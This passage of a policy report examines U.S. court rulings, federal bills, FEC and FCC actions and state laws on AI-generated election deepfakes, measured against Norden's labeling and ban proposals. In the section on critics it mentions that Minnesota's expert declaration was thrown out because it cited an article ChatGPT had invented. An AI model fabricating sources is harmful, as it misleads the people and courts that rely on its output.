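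That directly challenges Norden's legal case for labels. His proposal avoids some of AB 2839's defects because it calls for a short notice, focuses on paid campaign material and could exempt satire. Mendez even criticised AB 2839 for singling out satire instead of requiring labels on deceptive content generally. But if other courts apply strict scrutiny to every compelled label on political speech, a shorter notice may not be enough. The judgment does not bind other courts, and its injunction protects only Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert.

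The other law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez struck it down on August 5, 2025. He held that Section 230 overrode the entire law, as Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) explains. He did not decide the First Amendment claim, and the ruling applied to only two platforms, Legal Newsline reported. Norden's proposed platform duties could face the same Section 230 objection if they made a platform liable for failing to label a user's post.

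### The Hawaii ruling

Hawaii's Act 191 banned the reckless distribution of deceptive digital media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The ban applied from February of each election year until the general election, a much longer period than under Texas's or Minnesota's law. Material with a disclaimer was legal, but in a video the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest other text. Edited material also had to cite its original sources.

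One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI-generated image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels." She said she would keep it to herself rather than add a disclaimer or risk prosecution.

On January 30, 2026, three days before the restrictions were due to resume, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that Act 191 was unconstitutional (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She permanently barred its enforcement, according to Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026). She treated the disclaimer as compelled speech, applied strict scrutiny, and found that the state had not shown why public education, corrections and existing laws would be inadequate.

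Act 191 already contained the two main tests in Norden's design. The media had to show someone doing or saying something that never happened, and a reasonable viewer had to believe it. The law still failed under the First Amendment because it also covered private messages to a single person and punished people for ignoring a mere "risk" of harm. Norden's case therefore depends on his limits on who and what the rules cover, and on the intent requirement in his bans on deepfakes about voting.

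Norden's preference for rules that cover every editing tool could create a First Amendment problem. Park saw Act 191's failure to define "digital technology" as a flaw because the phrase could include any alteration, however minor. But Norden would require a substantial change in what viewers think happened, which excludes retouching.

Park and Mendez both treated special rules for broadcasters as discrimination between speakers. The press exemption that Weiner and Norden recommend could face the same objection, although campaign finance law offers a long-standing precedent for such an exemption.

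### The challenges to Minnesota's law

Minnesota's ban remains in force, and no court has decided whether it violates the First Amendment. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's post of the Harris video, asked for a preliminary injunction. A district court refused on January 10, 2025, and the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal on February 9, 2026.

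The appeals court held that Kohls had no standing to sue because a reasonable person would not mistake a labeled parody for a real recording. Franson did have standing because she had shared the video without a label. But she had waited 16 months to challenge the law, which she had voted for, and the judges considered that delay too long for emergency relief.

Weiner and Norden wrote in 2023 that Minnesota's law exempted parody. Kohls's lawyers say it has no such exemption, and the statutory text that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes contains none. The Eighth Circuit instead relied on the definition of a deepfake to protect Kohls. In its petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the statute's test is only how realistic a video is, and that the word "parody" appeared in the title, not in the video. Under the court's reading, the same joke can be lawful when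 its author posts it and potentially criminal when someone else shares it without the title. Norden's labeling rule mostly avoids this problem because it targets paid communicators, not ordinary users.

The Eighth Circuit denied rehearing, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with a separate suit by X Corp., the owner of X, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that in December 2025 a judge rejected X's argument that Section 230 overrides Minnesota's law but did not address its free-speech claim. X had not shown that the law could harm the company, according to Weld (2025) in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. X's First Amendment claim is still pending but on hold, according to FindLaw.

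### The critics' case

Critics argue that a state should try answering deepfakes with the truth before it bans them. The plaintiffs' experts in California and Hawaii pointed to crowdsourced fact-checking, such as Community Notes on X, which already operates on a large scale. Hawaii's own expert agreed that media literacy makes people less likely to believe deepfakes and objected mainly to the cost of teaching it. Minnesota submitted an expert declaration on the limits of counterspeech, but the district court threw it out because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented.

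Weiner and Norden answer that there is little time to debunk a fake just before people vote. This argument is convincing for a robocall on the eve of a primary, but less so for a video posted two months earlier. The 2025 agenda also recommends voter education and official corrections, which a judge could cite as less restrictive alternatives to its proposed bans.

Another objection is that existing law already covers the worst cases. The Hawaii plaintiffs noted that the state already prohibits knowingly publishing false information about the time, date, place or means of voting. Candidates can also sue for defamation, and Weiner and Norden often prefer defamation suits for damage to reputations. On voting, Panditharatne and colleagues reply that current laws leave gaps. Virginia's law, for example, covers false information about matters such as election dates, polling places and registration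 status. A fake video of a broken voting machine doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

Deepfake bans may deter satire even without convictions, because people can't predict who will sue them. Reason's *Deepfake Crackdowns Threaten Free Speech* warns of "bounty hunters" as well as criminal penalties. Norden addresses this concern with exemptions and a focus on paid advertisers. But the proposed ban on voter suppression deepfakes applies to anyone and lets voters and advocacy groups sue, so it shares part of the defect that Mendez found in AB 2839. The best defense of the ban is that the agenda's wording seems to require a plaintiff to prove intent to stop people from voting. A joke would rarely meet that standard, though its author might still have to pay for a legal defense.

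Critics also ask why a lie should become illegal when someone puts it in a video. The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii argued that written misinformation can be just as convincing and spread just as quickly. Norden and his co-authors have a good answer on voting procedures, because their ban would cover text too. For fabricated fraud, they would regulate only images, audio and video, so they would presumably have to argue that these have a special force because they appear to show the event itself.

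## Rules from Congress, federal agencies and the states

No single body could adopt all of Norden's proposals. Congress can regulate ads in any medium for federal races. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces existing federal campaign finance laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcast, cable and satellite services and telephone calls, but not online political ads. States write the rules for their own candidates and for much of the voting process, but federal campaign finance law overrides some state rules in federal races.

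Regulating a fabricated clip of a candidate for governor is therefore mainly up to that candidate's state. If the clip shows a U.S. Senate candidate, state law may not apply, and no federal rule requires a label.

### Congress

In his 2023 statement, Norden asked Congress for labels, public ad files and a law against knowingly spreading false voting information. He also wanted money for tools that trace where content came from, and government-verified social media accounts for election offices, similar to a German scheme. He did not ask for a ban on candidate deepfakes, although senators from both parties had proposed one two months earlier.

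That proposal was the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. It and three other bills differ mainly in what would trigger them.

| Bill | Main rule | How it differs from Norden's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Bans knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made audio or visual media of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money, with exceptions for news and satire | Bans material that the 2025 agenda would mostly label, and has no pre-election window |
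| REAL Political Advertisements Act | Requires a disclaimer on political ads that contain AI-generated material | Covers harmless uses of AI but not fakes made with ordinary editing tools |
| Honest Ads Act | Makes large online platforms keep public records of political ads | Norden would add information about the use of AI |
| AI Ads Act | Extends an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to content made wholly or partly with AI | Requires no label and leaves ordinary editing to existing law |

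None of them has become law. The Senate Rules Committee approved the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in May 2024, but the full Senate never passed it. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced the AI Ads Act in July 2026, according to *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026). A month later, Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* reported that Congress had still not set a baseline standard for election deepfakes. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

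Congress has made more progress on deepfakes outside elections. The Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent, took effect in May 2026. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a bill that would require platforms to remove deepfakes of people who had not licensed them, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported. A candidate might be able to use such a law, but it would not cover a fake video of an unidentifiable person stuffing a ballot box.

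Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, which improved the prospects for an election bill. Axios reported that House Democrats planned to push one in 2027 if they regained power. Democratic leaders will be able to schedule hearings and votes that Republican leaders could have refused. President Trump could still veto the bill, and a ban on candidate deepfakes would face the same First Amendment objections that defeated the laws in California and Hawaii.

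### The Federal Election Commission

In 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the FEC for a rule clarifying that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deceptive AI content in campaign ads. The ban stops a federal candidate, or someone working for one, from falsely claiming to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them. A separate provision forbids anyone to raise money by falsely claiming to speak for a candidate or party.

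Public Citizen argued that a candidate who fakes an opponent's voice is speaking in the opponent's name. That reading is plausible for a fake recording with no sponsor's name, but harder to apply to an ad that ends with "paid for by" and the name of the candidate who made it, because that candidate has not hidden who is speaking.

The commission asked for public comments but moved slowly. By May 2024 Public Citizen was accusing it of deliberately delaying, according to RNA News' *15 states enact laws to regulate AI deepfakes in elections* (2024). That September the FEC declined to write a new rule and instead issued an interpretation under which the misrepresentation ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

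This is close to Norden's view that the tool used to make a fake should not matter, but the statute is no broader than before. Campaigns have no new duty to label anything. The main provision still binds only candidates and their agents, so an independent PAC can release a fake of a candidate without violating the statute, unless it uses the fake to solicit money fraudulently.

A video released by the National Republican Senatorial Committee in October 2025, during a government shutdown, shows the gap. The AI-generated video depicted Chuck Schumer, by then the Senate minority leader, saying that "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a reporter, but the footage was fake. The party committee is not a candidate, and it added a small notice that the video was AI-generated. The video is also a hard case for Norden's test. The scene never took place, but the committee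 could argue that viewers got much the same understanding of what Schumer had said because the quotation was real.

The AI Ads Act would widen the statute by dropping the requirement that a misrepresentation be "damaging". This change would make cases easier to prove and might answer part of Judge Mendez's objection that California's law is one-sided. The Act would also turn bipartisan FEC recommendations into law.

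The FEC would need a quorum to enforce even a better statute. It has six seats and needs four members for a quorum, but it had only two during the 2026 campaign. Without a quorum, it cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law stays in force, and the commission can enforce it once it regains a quorum.

The FEC still had no quorum on December 7, 2026. Greenwood (2026) reported that day, in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, that senators expected to vote in the evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. The lapse had lasted 19 months, about twice as long as any previous lapse. More than 300 enforcement cases had piled up, and roughly a third of them were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

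Confirming both nominees would give the Federal Election Commission two Republicans and two Democrats. The commission needs four votes to adopt a rule or pursue a violation, so every member would have to agree. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Senate Rules Committee had split along party lines over the nominees. The commission seems unlikely to adopt a new deepfake rule unless Congress orders one.

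### The Federal Communications Commission

In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters, cable operators and satellite providers to ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated content. If an ad did, the company would have to say so on air and in its public political file. The proposal covered candidate ads and issue ads, and it would not have prohibited any of them.

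Like the REAL Political Advertisements Act, the FCC's proposal would have applied to harmless AI content as well as deceptive fakes. It would also have covered only media under the FCC's authority, so an ad that carried a notice on television could have run online without one. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who had opposed the proposal, became chairman in January 2025, and the FCC did not adopt it. As Shapanka pointed out in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, there were still no federal rules on AI in elections by the 2026 midterms.

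The FCC has done more about phone calls. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden robocall, it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal robocall law, which generally requires callers to get consent first. Panditharatne and colleagues want the FCC to finish the process it began that August to strengthen the consent rules for AI calls. They also want it to make clear that the stronger rules apply to political robocalls to mobile phones. They think Congress should close a loophole that lets political callers reach some landlines without consent.

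### Norden's reading of the state laws

When Norden surveyed the states in November 2023, only California, Texas, Minnesota and Washington had laws on deceptive election media. The California and Washington laws covered only fakes of candidates and allowed them if they carried a disclosure. Texas and Minnesota banned deceptive election media and did not limit their laws to fakes of candidates, so those laws could also cover a fake of an election official.

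Norden also noted that these state laws applied to ordinary people. Federal campaign finance law mostly regulates candidates, parties and committees that raise or spend certain amounts, but the state laws had no spending threshold. Norden did not criticise this breadth, and he told Congress that the states' ideas should be part of its debate. A month later, he and Weiner gave ordinary people's posts the lowest priority for regulation. Hawaii's later defeat in court supports that choice.

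The number of proposals then grew quickly. In an August 2024 analysis, Norden counted 151 state bills on deepfakes or other deceptive media between January and July of that year. According to NBC News, he judged many of the new laws vulnerable in court or too narrow. A law can have both problems, as with the Texas ban, which carries criminal penalties but covers only video.

State bills dealt almost exclusively with deepfakes in political communications, according to a Brennan Center analysis summarised by Tisler and Clapman (2024) in *Chatbots spread false information*. Tisler and Clapman wanted future bills to address other false information that AI makes possible, such as chatbots' wrong answers about ballot deadlines.

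### How many states have laws

Public Citizen counted 15 states with election deepfake laws in May 2024, ten of which had acted in the previous four months. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* put the number at 28 in January 2026. By June the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted 31, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Of these, 28 required disclosure, and Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited some deepfakes even when labeled.

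Other reports give the total as 29. Axios used the same organisation's figures but left out California and Hawaii, where courts have permanently blocked the laws. Both had been among the disclosure states, so about 26 disclosure laws and three bans were in effect before the midterms. Hawaii has since passed a different law prohibiting deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent.

The disclosure laws vary widely. Colorado and Utah require details such as who made the deepfake, when they made it, and how they edited it. That information would help a reporter, but it is much more than the short, plain notice that Norden and his co-authors recommend.

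Two Louisiana laws from 2026 come closer to their design. One requires a warning on campaign ads that falsely depict a candidate. The other requires calls that imitate a public figure's voice to disclose this at the beginning, which would prevent callers from leaving the disclaimer until near the end, as happened in Slovakia. But the ad law excludes candidates for federal office, the Kansas Press Association notes, so a fabricated video of a congressional candidate needs no warning. Its penalties are also severe for a labeling rule, with up to two years in prison for the person responsible if an unlabeled ad damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters.

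Maryland's ban took effect on June 1, 2026, and applies all year. Like Norden's proposals, it covers AI and other digital tools, and it requires the state's top election administrator to correct credible reports of false information about voting procedures, results or rights. Unlike the bans that Norden and his co-authors propose, it also applies to people who act recklessly. A violation requires actual or intended harm to a voter, potential voter or ballot petition, but the law does not define harm. That vagueness could lead to the same kind of challenge that succeeded in California.

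### Enforcement and the ads of 2026

In January 2025 Larkin found no apparent prosecutions under these state laws from the most recent elections and called the laws largely symbolic. The best-known penalties, for the New Hampshire robocall, came under older law. The FCC settled with one of the telephone companies and fined the consultant behind the call $6 million for using faked caller ID.

One reason may be that civil enforcement usually depends on the person in the deepfake asking a court to stop its distribution. When 20 states had such laws, the R Street Institute found that 13 relied on civil penalties alone, five had both civil and criminal penalties, and two had only criminal ones. A candidate may not want to spend the last week of a campaign in court, drawing more attention to the fake. If a video shows an invented poll worker, there may be nobody to bring the case. Alabama, Hawaii,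 Minnesota, Mississippi and Oregon also let certain officials seek an injunction, although Hawaii can no longer enforce its law.

Political ads made or enhanced with AI had meanwhile become common. By early September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 of them in that election cycle, the Kansas Press Association reports. They accounted for nearly $80 million in spending, and about seven in ten did not disclose the use of AI.

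That is weak evidence of lawbreaking, because the count includes harmless uses of AI and ads that no state disclosure law covered. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes a July 2026 ad that showed California's governor, Gavin Newsom, running a robotic Democratic Party machine that chose Xavier Becerra as his successor. No reasonable viewer would believe that the machine existed, so Norden's rule would probably not require a label. The Wesleyan figure does show that voluntary disclosure is far from universal. Someone would have to check each ad for a convincing depiction of an event that never happened to find out how many needed a label under Norden's test.

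### Federal attempts to block state laws

In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to impose a ten-year freeze on states' enforcement of most AI regulation. They put the freeze in a large budget bill and tied it to federal money for AI infrastructure and rural internet access. Supporters said that differing state laws burdened developers and weakened the United States in its competition with China.

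The Brennan Center's *Congress Shouldn't Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025) objected that a congressional freeze on state AI laws would remove protections without replacing them. It estimated that the freeze could halt more than 149 existing laws in over 40 states. It also found that most of these laws regulated people who misuse AI, not the companies that develop it, so suspending them would do little to reduce the burden on developers.

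The freeze would have covered laws that limited or regulated "AI models" and "AI systems", and the Brennan Center was unsure whether courts would apply it to rules for people who spread deepfakes. It would have been much more likely to cover the watermarking and developer liability rules that Norden and his co-authors want states to pass, because those regulate the models' makers directly.

Opponents of the freeze included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze on July 1, 2025. That November, House Republican leaders considered using the annual defense bill to override state AI laws, according to a Center for American Progress report on moratoriums and federal preemption. The bill passed without such a provision, but in December President Trump ordered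 the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The objections to the freeze are the Brennan Center's, not a statement by Norden. His 2023 survey and the 2025 agenda both predate the freeze. Both favour state action. The survey treated state laws as a source of ideas for Congress, and Panditharatne and colleagues wrote that states had "a major role to play in 2025 and beyond". But most of the proposals in both documents are addressed to Congress and the states alike, so it is unclear whether Norden would accept a strong federal labeling law that replaced state laws.
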